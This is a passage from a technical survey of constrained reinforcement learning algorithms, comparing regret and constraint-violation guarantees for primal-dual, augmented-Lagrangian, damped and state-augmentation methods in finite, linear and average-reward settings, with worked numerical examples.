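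For a fixed multiplier, however, the problem is unconstrained and the backward pass works as before. Liu, Li and Yang therefore plan by repeatedly adjusting a multiplier, which they round to a finite grid so that the proof can cover every value it might take. In each episode the agent plays a mixture of the resulting policies, which solves the constrained problem only approximately. It is unknown whether algorithms that use an exact linear programme need more data. No lower bound separates the two approaches, and the extra factor of $SH$ may come only from the proof technique.

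## Finite problems: gradient steps in place of the linear programme

Most practical algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning adjust a policy and a multiplier in small steps instead of solving a linear programme. Efroni and colleagues analysed two such algorithms alongside OptCMDP, for the same finite problem and with similar confidence intervals, so most of the difference in the guarantees comes from the planner. Both algorithms keep the $\sqrt K$ rate, but only for weak regret and weak violation. No method that takes little computation achieved that rate for strong regret and strong violation until 2025.

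### Two cheaper planners

OptDual-CMDP uses the same optimistic rewards $\tilde r$, optimistic costs $\tilde c$ and set of transition models as OptCMDP. It starts with the multiplier $\lambda_1 = 0$ and does the following in each episode:

1. Solve the unconstrained problem with reward $\tilde r - \lambda_k \tilde c$, choosing a policy $\pi_k$ and a transition model from the set together.
2. Move the multiplier in proportion to the predicted excess cost, $\lambda_{k+1} = [\lambda_k + \eta(\tilde V_c^k - b)]_+$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
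3. Play $\pi_k$ and add the observations to the data.

Dynamic programming handles step 1. At each state-action pair, the backward pass assigns as much probability as the intervals allow to the next states with the highest values. If it sorts the next states once per step, the pass takes about $S^2AH$ operations, or 2 million in the 100-state example. The extended linear programme for that example also has 2 million variables, but a general solver needs far more work than one pass over them.

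OptPrimalDual-CMDP does not optimise over policies at all. Like OptCMDP-bonus, it works in the single average model with bonuses. Each episode has three computations:

1. Evaluate the current policy with one backward pass for reward and one for cost, which gives $Q_r^k$ and $Q_c^k$. Values that leave the possible range are cut back on the way.
2. Shift the policy towards actions with a better score,
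$$\pi_{k+1,h}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{k,h}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(\eta'\,(Q_{r,h}^k(s,a) - \lambda_k Q_{c,h}^k(s,a))\big).$$
3. Update the multiplier as before, but cap it at a fixed maximum.

If one action scores 1 higher than another and $\eta' = 0.01$, the ratio of their probabilities grows by about one per cent. The backward pass also fixes OptCMDP-bonus's problem with inflated values. In the 100-state example, the part of the bound that does not grow with $K$ falls from 34 trillion back to 12 million.

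Let $\rho$ be the bound on the multiplier that Slater's condition provides, the reward gap divided by the margin. With the factor $A$ restored as before, the leading terms of the weak regret are

$$\sqrt{SA\,\mathcal N H^4K} + \rho H\sqrt K \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{SA\,\mathcal N H^4K} + (1+\rho)H^2\sqrt K$$

for OptDual-CMDP and OptPrimalDual-CMDP respectively. In the 100-state example with $\rho = 20$, the new terms are $400\sqrt K$ and $8{,}400\sqrt K$, next to a first term of $126{,}000\sqrt K$. The violation bounds rise by a similarly small amount. Both algorithms need Slater's condition, whereas OptCMDP needs only some policy that meets the limit. The safe policy can remain unknown, but the step size depends on $\rho$, so the learner needs a value for it.

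### Why the multiplier oscillates

The multiplier is a running total of excess cost. Each update adds at least $\eta$ times the excess, so the total signed excess after $K$ episodes is at most $\lambda_{K+1}/\eta$. If the multiplier stays bounded and $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, weak violation is of order $\sqrt K$, apart from estimation errors. But in this total, episodes under the limit cancel episodes over it. The agent that alternates between "fast" and "slow" is ½ over the limit in one episode and ½ under it in the next, so over 1,000 episodes its weak violation is 0 and its strong violation is 250.

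OptDual-CMDP does almost exactly this in the two-action problem, even when it is given the model. For $K = 1{,}000$, its step size is $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.032. It plays fast 64 times in a row while the multiplier climbs from 0 to just above 1. From then on it alternates between slow and fast, so every second policy exceeds the limit by ½, and this planning error never shrinks. Its weak violation is 32, close to $\sqrt{1000}$, but its strong violation is 266.

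OptPrimalDual-CMDP changes its policy gradually, but this does not solve the problem. Suppose it is given the model, uses the same small step size $\eta$ for both updates, and starts with a probability $p = ½$ of playing fast and a multiplier of 0. This policy is already the best permitted one, but while the multiplier is below 1, fast scores higher than slow, so $p$ rises. By the time the multiplier reaches 1, $p$ is about 0.90. The cost is now well over the limit, so the multiplier keeps rising and reaches 2 by the time $p$ is back at ½. Then $p$ falls to about 0.10, the multiplier drops back to 0, and the cycle starts again.

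The size of these swings follows from a quantity that stays almost constant,

$$\Phi = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_k) + \tfrac12(\lambda_k - \lambda^*)^2 ,$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the current policy is from the best one. To first order in the step size, whatever one term loses the other gains. Smaller steps therefore make the cycle slower but not smaller. Each full cycle adds $2/\eta$ to strong violation and nothing to weak violation. With $\eta = 1/\sqrt K$, strong violation comes to about $K/7$.

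(Efroni and colleagues cap the multiplier at $\rho$, which is exactly 1 in this problem. With that cap, fast never scores worse than slow, so $p$ never comes back down and even weak violation grows linearly. The cap has to be well above the best multiplier, and $2\rho$ is enough.)

In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) observed the same behaviour in simulations of both algorithms. They used random problems with five states, five actions and five steps, and made the safety signal conflict with the reward, since otherwise the constraint is too easy to satisfy. The algorithms kept violating the constraint for as long as they ran. A larger learning rate made the oscillation faster without changing its size.

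Averaging hides the oscillation because the average of $p$ over a full cycle is ½. Many theorems therefore concern a mixture policy, which picks one past episode at random and replays its policy. The mixture's expected cost, averaged over the random pick, is close to the limit, but in the example the policy it picks has about an even chance of breaking the limit. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that most existing guarantees for primal-dual methods concern averages, mixtures or weak regret.

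Efroni and colleagues suspected in 2020 that their weaker guarantee reflected a limitation of the method rather than of their analysis, and the two-action problem supports this. They left open whether a different method based on multipliers could do better.

### A quadratic penalty

The first repair made the penalty curved. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, used the augmented Lagrangian, a standard tool of constrained optimisation. Their algorithm, OptAug-CMDP, chooses a policy and a transition model from the confidence set to maximise

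$$\tilde V_r^\pi - \frac{1}{2\eta_k}\big[\lambda_k + \eta_k(\tilde V_c^\pi - b)\big]_+^2$$

and then updates the multiplier as before, with step size $\eta_k$. In the two-action problem with $\eta_k = 10$ and $\lambda_k = 0$, the maximum is at $p = 0.6$. The update raises the multiplier to 1, and the next maximum is at $p = ½$, where the algorithm stays. The squared term singles out the fair coin, which the ordinary Lagrangian cannot do.

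The algorithm still has to solve a non-linear planning problem in every episode. The objective includes the square of an expected total cost, which is not a sum of expected costs per step, so a single backward pass can't maximise the objective. The problem is convex in the occupancies $z$ from the extended linear programme, and Müller and colleagues solve it with the Frank-Wolfe method. Each iteration replaces the square with its linear approximation at the current solution, solves the resulting unconstrained problem by dynamic programming, and moves the current solution part of the way towards the result.

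With one constraint, the proved bound on the number of dynamic programmes per episode is of order $\eta_k S^2AH/\varepsilon_k$, where $\varepsilon_k$ is the permitted planning error. The regret theorem uses $\eta_k$ proportional to $k^{2.5}$ and $\varepsilon_k$ proportional to $1/\eta_k$, so the bound grows as $k^5$. In the 100-state example, the tenth episode could require about 200 billion dynamic programmes, ignoring constants. The linear programme does not grow with $k$, so by these bounds the gradient method soon needs more computation than the linear programme it replaced. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that their subroutine needs more computation than that of OptDual-CMDP and leave improvements open.

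The bounds on strong regret and strong violation both have leading term $\sqrt{SA\,\mathcal N H^4K}$, the same as OptCMDP's. But the agent must know a strictly safe policy and a lower bound on its margin, and must first play that policy for long enough that it also counts as safe under later estimates. With a margin of 1 in the 100-state example, the proof uses an initial phase of at least 16 billion episodes, up to constants and logarithms.

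### Damping the oscillation

Müller and colleagues (2024) returned to updates that need only a few policy evaluations per episode, and damped them by adding $\tau\big(\mathcal H(\pi) + \tfrac12\lambda^2\big)$ to the Lagrangian, where $\mathcal H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are. The policy update then favours randomness, and the multiplier $\lambda$ is multiplied by $1-\eta\tau$ before each step. The quantity $\Phi$, measured from the optimum of the modified problem, now contracts by the same factor in every episode, apart from errors that can be limited with small steps and more data.

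The optimum of the modified problem differs slightly from the one the agent wants. In the two-action problem with $\tau = 0.1$, the updates converge to $p \approx 0.60$, almost 0.1 above the limit. A smaller $\tau$ brings this point closer to ½ but weakens the damping. Müller and colleagues balance these effects with $\tau = K^{-1/7}$ and prove bounds of order $K^{0.93}$ on strong regret and strong violation. This was the first sublinear strong guarantee for an efficient primal-dual method in an unknown CMDP. It also covers last-iterate convergence, so the policy itself approaches the best permitted one without averaging.

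The exponent on $K$, the number of episodes, is $13/14$, so the guaranteed average violation shrinks only as $K^{-1/14}$. Halving it takes about 16,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under a square-root bound. The algorithm does not need a known safe policy. Müller and colleagues say it needs no prior knowledge of the CMDP, but the step size and the cap in their theorem both depend on the Slater margin.

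In simulations, the damped versions settled down and had lower strong regret than the originals, but higher weak regret. The parameters in these simulations were tuned by experiment. With the theorem's parameters, the benefit took many episodes to appear.

### A multiplier without memory

*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) recovered the square-root rate by changing the multiplier update. After each episode, its algorithm, CPD-PO, uses optimistic costs to estimate the cost of the policy it has just played. The multiplier is 0 if the estimate is within the limit and $(H+1)/\xi$ otherwise, where $\xi$ is the largest margin by which any policy meets the limit. Past excess therefore does not accumulate in the multiplier. The policy then takes a small step using the resulting reward.

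In the two-action problem, $\xi = ½$ and the larger value is 4. A policy with $p \le ½$ scores $p$, and one with $p > ½$ scores $p - 4(p - ½) = 2 - 3p$. The score has a single peak at $p = ½$, the fair coin. The penalty pushes $p$ back as soon as it passes ½, whereas in the older methods the multiplier has to build up first. The policy can still overshoot by about the size of one step.

For one constraint and a known model, the proof is short. Any policy that exceeds the limit by $x$ can earn at most $Hx/\xi$ more than the best permitted policy, because blending it with the safest policy would otherwise give something permitted and better. A penalty of $(H+1)x/\xi$ therefore outweighs the gain. Write $L_k$ for the penalised score of $\pi_k$. It follows that

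$$\big[V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\pi_k}\big]_+ \le V_r^{\pi^*} - L_k, \qquad \frac1\xi\big[V_c^{\pi_k} - b\big]_+ \le V_r^{\pi^*} - L_k .$$

The right-hand side is never negative, so its terms cannot cancel when summed over episodes. The remaining step is to show that the sum is of order $\sqrt K$. The penalty switches on and off as the policy changes, so CPD-PO needs a policy optimiser whose guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards. Luo, Wei and Lee published one in 2021. It updates the policy state by state instead of optimising over occupancy measures. When the model is unknown, the inequalities hold up to estimation errors, which also sum to order $\sqrt K$.

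With one constraint, the bounds are of order

$$\frac{H^4S\sqrt{AK}}{\xi} \quad\text{for strong regret and}\quad H^4S\sqrt{AK} \quad\text{for strong violation,}$$

plus terms that do not grow with $K$. (The paper counts a state separately at each step, which accounts for one factor of $H$.) For a margin of 1 in the 100-state example, both are 400 times OptCMDP's bound. CPD-PO also takes $\xi$ as an input, and it has no last-iterate guarantee. A strong bound limits how many episodes can be badly unsafe, but the final policy could still be one of them.

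In finite problems, gradient steps do not rule out the strong square-root guarantee. The first algorithms lost it because their multipliers oscillated, and their analyses could bound only signed totals. This conclusion is narrow because the linear programme was already solvable in polynomial time, so these methods replace a tractable planner with one that needs less computation. They also evaluate a policy exactly in the estimated model by a backward pass over a table of states, which is impossible when there are too many states to list.

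### A shrinking safety margin

CPD-PO's strong violation can still grow with $\sqrt K$. FlexDOME, the algorithm in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, keeps it nearly constant by combining the damped updates with a stricter limit of $b - \epsilon_t$ in episode $t$. The safety margin $\epsilon_t$ shrinks over time. In the two-action problem, lowering the limit by exactly $\tau$ moves the resting point of the damped updates from 0.60 back to ½.

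In general, the margin also has to cover the optimisation and estimation errors. The proof bounds the violation in a late episode by

$$\Big[H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_t} + \frac{4H}{\xi}\tau_t - \epsilon_t\Big]_+ ,$$

where the first term measures the distance from the modified optimum and the second the shift that damping causes. With $\tau_t = t^{-1/6}$ and step size $t^{-5/6}$, both terms shrink at least as fast as $t^{-1/6}$, up to logarithms. A margin of the same order with a large enough constant eventually exceeds them, and from then on the bound on violation is zero. Total strong violation is therefore constant up to logarithmic factors. The stricter limit costs reward in every episode, so strong regret is of order $K^{5/6}$, which is worse than CPD-PO's $\sqrt K$. FlexDOME also has a last-iterate guarantee. It assumes that a strictly safe policy exists but not that the agent knows it, although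 the cap on the multiplier again depends on the Slater margin.

The constant can be enormous. The prescribed safety margin is at least $3.6\sqrt{H^3C_B}\,t^{-1/6}$, where $C_B$ depends on the size of the problem. With $H=20$ steps per episode and $C_B$ set to just 1, the margin starts above 300, although the total cost of an episode cannot exceed 20, and takes more than $10^{16}$ episodes to fall below ½. Until the margin is small enough for some policy to meet the stricter limit, the proof allows the largest possible violation in every episode.

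The experiments used random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps, and multiplied the safety margin by $10^{-5}$. FlexDOME kept violations near zero, while the original primal-dual method and an earlier damped method oscillated and accumulated violations. When the limit was fixed, FlexDOME earned slightly less reward than the earlier damped method. Removing the damping brought the oscillations back. The experiments support combining damping with a safety margin, but they do not test the schedule for which the theorem holds.

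## Long-run average reward with linear features: the better bound has no efficient algorithm

Some tasks never reset, such as deciding when a battery-powered sensor should transmit or assigning jobs to machines on a server, so performance is measured by its long-run average. *Achieving Sub-Linear Regret in Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDP* (Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, 2023) gives three algorithms for constrained learning of such tasks in linear MDPs. The first has regret and constraint violation of order $\sqrt{d^3T}$ after $T$ steps with $d$ features, but its planner must solve a non-convex problem, and no efficient way to solve it is known. The other two run in polynomial time, but one needs far more data and the other needs much stronger assumptions.

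### Gain, bias and span

The gain $J_r^\pi$ of a policy $\pi$ is its long-run average reward per step, and $J_g^\pi$ is its long-run average utility. The agent must maximise $J_r^\pi$ subject to $J_g^\pi \ge b$. Over the $T$ steps of the actual run, regret is the sum of $J_r^* - r(s_t,a_t)$, where $J_r^*$ is the highest gain the constraint allows, and violation is the sum of $b - g(s_t,a_t)$. Negative terms can cancel positive ones in both sums, so the violation is weak.

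In an example with two states, A and B, the agent can stay or move. Staying in A earns reward 1, staying in B earns utility 1, and moving earns nothing. The average utility must be at least ½. An agent that leaves A with probability 0.01 per step and B with probability 0.0098 just meets this constraint and has an average reward of 0.49. It stays in each state for about 100 steps at a time, so it collects about 50 more reward in total if it starts in A than if it starts in B. This gap is the difference in bias between the two states. The span of a policy, $\mathrm{sp}(v)$, is the largest such difference between any two states, and it measures how much total reward the agent can lose by starting in a bad state.

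As the probability of leaving falls, the agent wastes fewer steps on moving and its reward approaches ½, but never reaches it, because an agent that never leaves stays where it started. This problem therefore has no best stationary policy, meaning one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Ghosh and colleagues' first two algorithms assume that a best stationary policy exists and that its gains do not depend on the starting state. Ghosh and colleagues state that finite weakly communicating problems satisfy this assumption. In such problems the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, point out that the assumption can fail in these problems because of the constraint. The two-state problem is weakly communicating but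 has no best stationary policy, so the algorithms need the assumption in addition to weak communication.

### The fixed-point problem

Let $f$ stand for either the reward $r$ or the utility $g$. Under the best policy, Bellman's equation relates the gain to the bias:

$$J_f + q_f(s,a) = f(s,a) + \mathbb E\,[v_f(s')], \qquad v_f(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, q_f(s,a).$$

In a linear MDP, $q_f(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top w_f$ for some weights $w_f$. The learner could estimate them by regression, with the target $f(s_\tau,a_\tau) - J_f + v_f(s_{\tau+1})$ for each past step $\tau$. But it knows neither $J_f$ nor $v_f$, and it doesn't know the policy that determines them. Algorithm 1 therefore makes all of these variables of one optimisation problem:

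$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{w_r,\,w_g,\,u_r,\,u_g,\,J_r,\,J_g,\,\omega}\;\; & J_r \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & w_f = \Lambda^{-1}\sum_{\tau<t}\phi(s_\tau,a_\tau)\big[f(s_\tau,a_\tau) - J_f + v_f(s_{\tau+1})\big] + u_f, \\
& v_f(s) = \sum_a \pi_\omega(a\mid s)\,\phi(s,a)^\top w_f, \\
& \pi_\omega(a \mid s) \propto \exp\!\big(\phi(s,a)^\top\omega\big), \quad \|\omega\|\le L, \\
& J_g \ge b, \quad \|u_f\|_\Lambda \le \beta_f, \quad \|w_f\| \le (2+\mathrm{sp}(v_f^*))\sqrt d .
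\end{aligned}
$$

The first constraint is a fixed-point equation because the weights determine the values $v_f$, the values determine the regression targets, and the regression must return the same weights. The matrix $\Lambda$ accumulates the features seen so far, as $V$ does in the linear bandit. The slack vector $u_f$ allows for estimation error, and its bound $\beta_f$ sets the size of the confidence set. The third line restricts the search to softmax policies with parameters $\omega$.

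Substituting the second line into the first multiplies the unknown probabilities $\pi_\omega(a \mid s_{\tau+1})$ by the unknown weights $w_f$. An equation with a product of unknowns need not define a convex set. For example, $xy = ½$ holds at $(½, 1)$ and at $(1, ½)$, but not at the midpoint $(¾, ¾)$. The softmax adds another nonlinearity, since each probability is a ratio of exponentials in $\omega$.

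If $\omega$ were fixed, every remaining constraint would be linear or a bound on a norm, and a standard convex solver could find the best weights, slack vectors and gains. Searching over $\omega$ is hard because it has $d$ coordinates and appears in both the reward and utility equations. With 20 features, a grid of ten values per coordinate contains $10^{20}$ policies. In finite problems, the planner could replace the product of a transition probability and an occupancy with a new variable. Here the same $w_f$ multiplies the action probabilities at every next state in the data, and separate new variables would drop the requirement that these products share $w_f$.

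Ghosh and colleagues write that Algorithm 1 "does not allow any efficient implementation" because the optimisation problem is so complicated. They base this judgement on the form of the problem and do not prove that it is NP-hard. The learner replans only when the determinant of $\Lambda$ has doubled. With ten-dimensional feature vectors of length at most 1, this happens at most about 170 times in a million steps, so the number of plans is not the obstacle.

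The regret proof relies on exact planning, as OptCMDP's does, and any shortfall in the planner's solution again adds directly to the bound. With an exact planner, regret is of order $\mathrm{sp}(v_r^*)\sqrt{d^3T}$ and violation is of order $\mathrm{sp}(v_g^*)\sqrt{d^3T}$, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt T$ rate, even in unconstrained finite problems.

This guarantee holds only if the best policy belongs to the softmax class. The proof needs the regression to be accurate for every value function that the planner might choose, so these functions must change little when their parameters change little. Without a constraint, the planner can use a greedy policy, and the maximum of $q$ over actions changes smoothly enough. With a constraint, the best policy may be greedy for neither reward nor utility, and a policy that is greedy for a weighted sum of the two can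 change abruptly. With "fast" and "slow", it switches from one action to the other as the multiplier passes 1. Softmax probabilities don't change abruptly, but a softmax policy with bounded $\omega$ takes every action with some probability in every state, so the theorem excludes any problem in which the best policy must never take some action.

### Two efficient algorithms

Algorithm 2 avoids the fixed point by cutting time into artificial episodes of $H$ steps. It sets the value after the last step to zero and works backwards with one regression per step, as in episodic linear CMDPs. It computes its policy as a softmax over the estimated reward value plus a multiplier times the estimated utility value, rather than searching over policies, and updates the multiplier after each episode.

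The artificial deadline introduces an error, because a policy's total over $H$ steps can differ from $H$ times its gain by up to its span. Over $T/H$ episodes, the error in reward can reach $\mathrm{sp}(v_r^*)\,T/H$. The algorithm also has to loosen the limit by a constant in each episode to keep the best long-run policy permitted, which adds a violation of order $T/H$. Longer episodes reduce both errors but increase the learning error, which is of order $H\sqrt{d^3T}$ because values over $H$ steps can be as large as $H$. Ghosh and colleagues balance the learning error against the other two with $H = T^{1/4}/d^{3/4}$, which gives regret and violation of order $(dT)^{3/4}$.

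Algorithm 3 does not use optimism. It assumes that under every policy the influence of the starting state decays exponentially fast, on a timescale $t_{\text{mix}}$. It also assumes that every policy explores all directions of the feature space, so that the smallest eigenvalue of its average $\phi\phi^\top$ is at least some $\sigma > 0$. The learner can therefore collect the data it needs with any policy. It estimates the values of its current policy from samples, shifts probability towards better actions and adjusts a multiplier. Regret and violation are of order $t_{\text{mix}}^{3/2}\sqrt T/\sigma$, where $1/\sigma$ is at least of order $d$. The algorithm can also reduce the total violation to zero by tightening the limit, once $T$ is large enough.

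These assumptions are demanding. In the two-state problem, if an agent always stays put, the effect of its starting state never fades. With one feature for each state-action pair, the exploration assumption fails whenever some state has more than one action, because a deterministic policy takes only one of them. Ghosh and colleagues say that knowing a single policy that explores well can replace the requirement that all policies do.

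| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Algorithm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret and violation | $\sqrt{d^3T}$ | $(dT)^{3/4}$ | $t_{\text{mix}}^{3/2}\sqrt T/\sigma$ |
| Steps for an average loss of 0.01, ignoring constants and problem size | 10,000 | 100 million | 10,000 |
| Efficient planner | none known | yes | yes |
| Best policy in the softmax class | required | not required | not required |
| Spans | known for the best policy | used to loosen the limit | controlled by $t_{\text{mix}}$ |
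| Strictly safe policy with known margin (Slater) | not required | required | required |
| Every policy mixes and explores | not required | not required | required |

Algorithm 1 needs the softmax assumption, while Algorithm 2 needs a safety margin instead, so the gap between 10,000 and 100 million steps cannot be attributed to polynomial running time alone. The constraint does not explain the whole gap either, because the efficient algorithm that Ghosh and colleagues cite for unconstrained linear MDPs also had regret of order $(dT)^{3/4}$. Their experiments covered only Algorithm 3.

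### A better efficient rate

In May 2026, Yu, Baek and Lee reduced the exponent for efficient algorithms from ¾ to ⅔. Their algorithm, PD-LSCVI-UCB, also uses artificial episodes and a multiplier, but it clips its value estimates. At each step of the backward pass, it lowers any value that exceeds the smallest one by more than $2\,\mathrm{sp}(v_r^*) + (4/\xi)\,\mathrm{sp}(v_g^*)$, where $\xi$ is the Slater margin. The best policy's true values stay within this range regardless of episode length, so the clipped estimates remain optimistic. Clipping reduces the learning error from order $H\sqrt{d^3T}$ to order $\sqrt{d^3T}$, times a factor that depends on the spans.

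The multiplier then limits the bounds. It changes once per episode, in proportion to an excess that can be as large as $H$, which adds an error of order $\sqrt{HT}$. Setting $H = T^{1/3}$ balances this error against the deadline error $T/H$ and gives bounds of order $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, reducing the average loss to 0.01 now takes a million steps.

The algorithm needs the Slater margin and the spans of the best policy as inputs, but it doesn't rely on the softmax assumption. Its clipping step takes a minimum over all states, so a direct implementation slows down as the number of states grows, a dependence that linear features are meant to remove. The theorem also requires the number of states to be finite.

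Yu, Baek and Lee first had to prove strong duality for finite weakly communicating problems in order to bound violation separately from regret. In the two-state problem, the agent divides its time among staying in A, staying in B and moving, and the possible divisions form a triangle. Stationary policies can reach every point of the triangle except the interior of the edge where the agent never moves. The reachable set is therefore not convex, and the constrained optimum lies at the midpoint of that edge, which no stationary policy reaches. Yu, Baek and Lee showed that in general only boundary points can be missing from the reachable set, and never corners. Policies can therefore come arbitrarily close to the optimum of a linear programme over the full set, and Yu, Baek and Lee use this to carry over strong duality from linear programming.

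### An efficient algorithm for finite problems

Finite problems had a similar gap until September 2026. For weakly communicating problems, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (Chen, Jain and Luo, 2022) gave an efficient algorithm that solves a linear programme over occupancy measures in each artificial episode. Its regret and violation are of order $T^{2/3}$. Another algorithm in the paper reduces both to order $\sqrt T$ by requiring that the planned policy's values differ little between states. This requirement is not linear in the occupancies, because action probabilities are ratios of occupancies and a state's value depends on products of these ratios over later steps. The planning problem is therefore non-convex, and again nobody knows an efficient way to solve it.

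Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, found an efficient algorithm with regret and violation of order $\sqrt T$. It keeps a running total $z$ of the violation so far and treats $z$ as part of the state. If a step changes the total from $z$ to $z'$, the agent receives

$$r(s,a) + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z'),$$

where $\Phi$ is zero for negative totals, grows quadratically up to $z = \sqrt T$ and then continues in a straight line with slope $2/\xi$. When the agent adds up these rewards over the whole run, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the total reward minus $\Phi$ at the final violation. The slope of $\Phi$ does the work of a multiplier, but the reward function on the enlarged state space never changes, so the $\sqrt{HT}$ error disappears. The planning problem no longer has a constraint, and dynamic programming with clipping solves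 it.

Suppose the agent knows the model in the fast-and-slow example and $T = 10{,}000$. The algorithm plans over episodes of 100 steps, and $\Phi(z) = z^2/50$ for total violations $z$ between 0 and 100. In the first episode, the best plan is to play fast 75 times, which leaves a total violation of 25. The slope of $\Phi$ there is 1, which equals the best multiplier. In every later episode the agent plays fast 50 times, so the total is still 25 at the end of the run.

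The method takes on the order of $S^2A\,T^{5/2}$ operations. With 100 states, 10 actions and 10,000 steps, that is about $10^{15}$ operations, or more than 11 days at a billion per second. The regret bound also contains a factor of $S^2A$, here 100,000, so the guaranteed average loss takes at least $10^{14}$ steps to fall to 0.01. The method needs the spans and the Slater margin, and the analysis assumes the agent knows the reward and utility functions.

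Yu, Bae and Lee tested the new algorithm for 32,000 steps on a problem with eight states and two actions. Its regret and violation grew sublinearly. Violation grew linearly for both Ghosh and colleagues' Algorithm 2 and Chen, Jain and Luo's efficient algorithm, which loosens its limit in every short episode. Yu, Bae and Lee gave their algorithm the true spans and margin, which a real learner would have to guess, and they tested it in only one small environment, which they had modified to make reward and constraint conflict.

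A learner with a simulator that returns a sample transition for any state and action does not need to explore, so it does not need an optimistic planner. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, repeatedly solve an ordinary discounted problem and adjust a multiplier. For an error of $\varepsilon$ they need a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, which corresponds to the $\sqrt T$ rate. They assume that the spans of all deterministic policies are bounded, and their output is a probability distribution from which the agent draws one policy to follow forever. In the two-state problem, the agent could toss a coin once to choose between staying in A and staying in B. This meets the limit on average, but half of all runs never earn any utility.

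### The linear case

No efficient $\sqrt T$ algorithm is known for weakly communicating linear CMDPs. Yu, Bae and Lee explain why their method for finite problems does not carry over. In a finite problem, the estimated transition probabilities are accurate enough for all bounded value functions at once. With linear features, the learner has to guarantee accurate regressions for every value function that the planner might produce. The values at one total $z$ depend on separate regression weights for each total that the agent can reach in the next step. If the algorithm rounds totals to multiples of $\Delta$, there can be about $2/\Delta$ such totals, and the learning error grows to order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T/\Delta}$. Coarser rounding reduces this error but adds another of order $\Delta T$. The best compromise, $\Delta = T^{-1/3}$, again gives $T^{2/3}$.

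Hong and Tewari (2025) closed this gap for the unconstrained problem in *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs*, achieving $\sqrt T$ regret in polynomial time without strong assumptions on mixing. Their proof requires value estimates to change little from one update to the next. A multiplier violates this condition because it changes the reward in every episode.

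No lower bound shows that an efficient algorithm for the constrained linear problem must do worse than $\sqrt T$. The lower bounds of order $\sqrt T$, such as those Wei and colleagues prove for the simulator setting, limit what any algorithm can learn from its data, however much it computes.

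## Safety in every episode: from exponential to polynomial planning cost

Linear CMDPs with episodes of fixed length are easier than tasks that never reset, because the learner can work backwards from the last step. Efficient algorithms with regret of order $\sqrt K$ have existed since 2020 for one kind of linear model and since 2022 for linear MDPs, but the early ones bounded only weak violation. The first algorithm with a bound on strong violation used a planner whose running time is exponential in episode length. Later algorithms run in polynomial time, and one of them has no violation in any episode.

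In the papers on this problem, a utility $u$ must reach a threshold, $V_u^\pi \ge b$, and $\xi$ is again the margin by which some policy exceeds it. The numerical examples below use $d = 20$ features, 10 actions, 10,000 episodes of 10 steps and $\xi = 1$.

### One multiplier update per episode

*Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2020) studies linear kernel CMDPs, in which $P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \psi(s,a,s')^\top\theta_h$. The learner knows the features $\psi$ and has to estimate $\theta_h$. One example is a mixture of known models with unknown weights. Linear kernel MDPs and linear MDPs both include all finite problems, but neither class contains the other.

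Several earlier methods fixed the multiplier and then called a solver to find a near-optimal policy for the weighted reward. Ding and colleagues thought such an oracle required too much computation for online use. Their algorithm, OPDOP, instead takes one small policy step per episode, as OptPrimalDual-CMDP does in finite problems. OPDOP's regret and weak violation are of order $dH^3\sqrt K$. This bound does not depend on the number of states, but the running time still can, because estimating a value requires integrating $\psi(s,a,s')V(s')$ over all next states.

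Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Constrained RL with Linear Function Approximation* (2022), avoided that integral for linear MDPs. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. For $f = r$ and $f = u$, it fits weights by regression on past episodes,

$$w_{f,h} = \Lambda_h^{-1}\sum_{\tau<k}\phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)\big[f_h(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau) + V_{f,h+1}(s_{h+1}^\tau)\big],$$

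and estimates values as

$$Q_{f,h}(s,a) = \min\big\{\phi(s,a)^\top w_{f,h} + \beta\,\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}},\; H\big\}.$$

The policy at step $h$ is a softmax of $Q_{r,h} + \lambda Q_{u,h}$. A greedy policy would break the proof for the same reason as in the average-reward problem. The backward pass evaluates the two $Q$ functions only at states the agent has already visited, so it takes order $d^2AHK$ operations, regardless of the number of states. In the example, that is about 400 million operations near the end of the run.

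The algorithm updates $\lambda$ once after each episode. Regret and weak violation are both of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$ when the margin is a fixed fraction of $H$. The bound covers only weak violation, and the proof does not rule out the multiplier oscillating as it does in finite problems. Ghosh and colleagues also showed that a slightly stricter threshold reduces weak violation to zero in long runs.

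### A search inside every episode

*Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL* (Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, 2024) bounds strong violation by searching for a new multiplier before each episode. The algorithm starts at $\lambda = 0$ and runs the backward pass. If the estimated utility is below $b$, it raises $\lambda$ by a small step $\eta$ and runs the pass again. It stops when the estimate reaches $b$ or $\lambda$ reaches $\sqrt K$, then plays the resulting policy.

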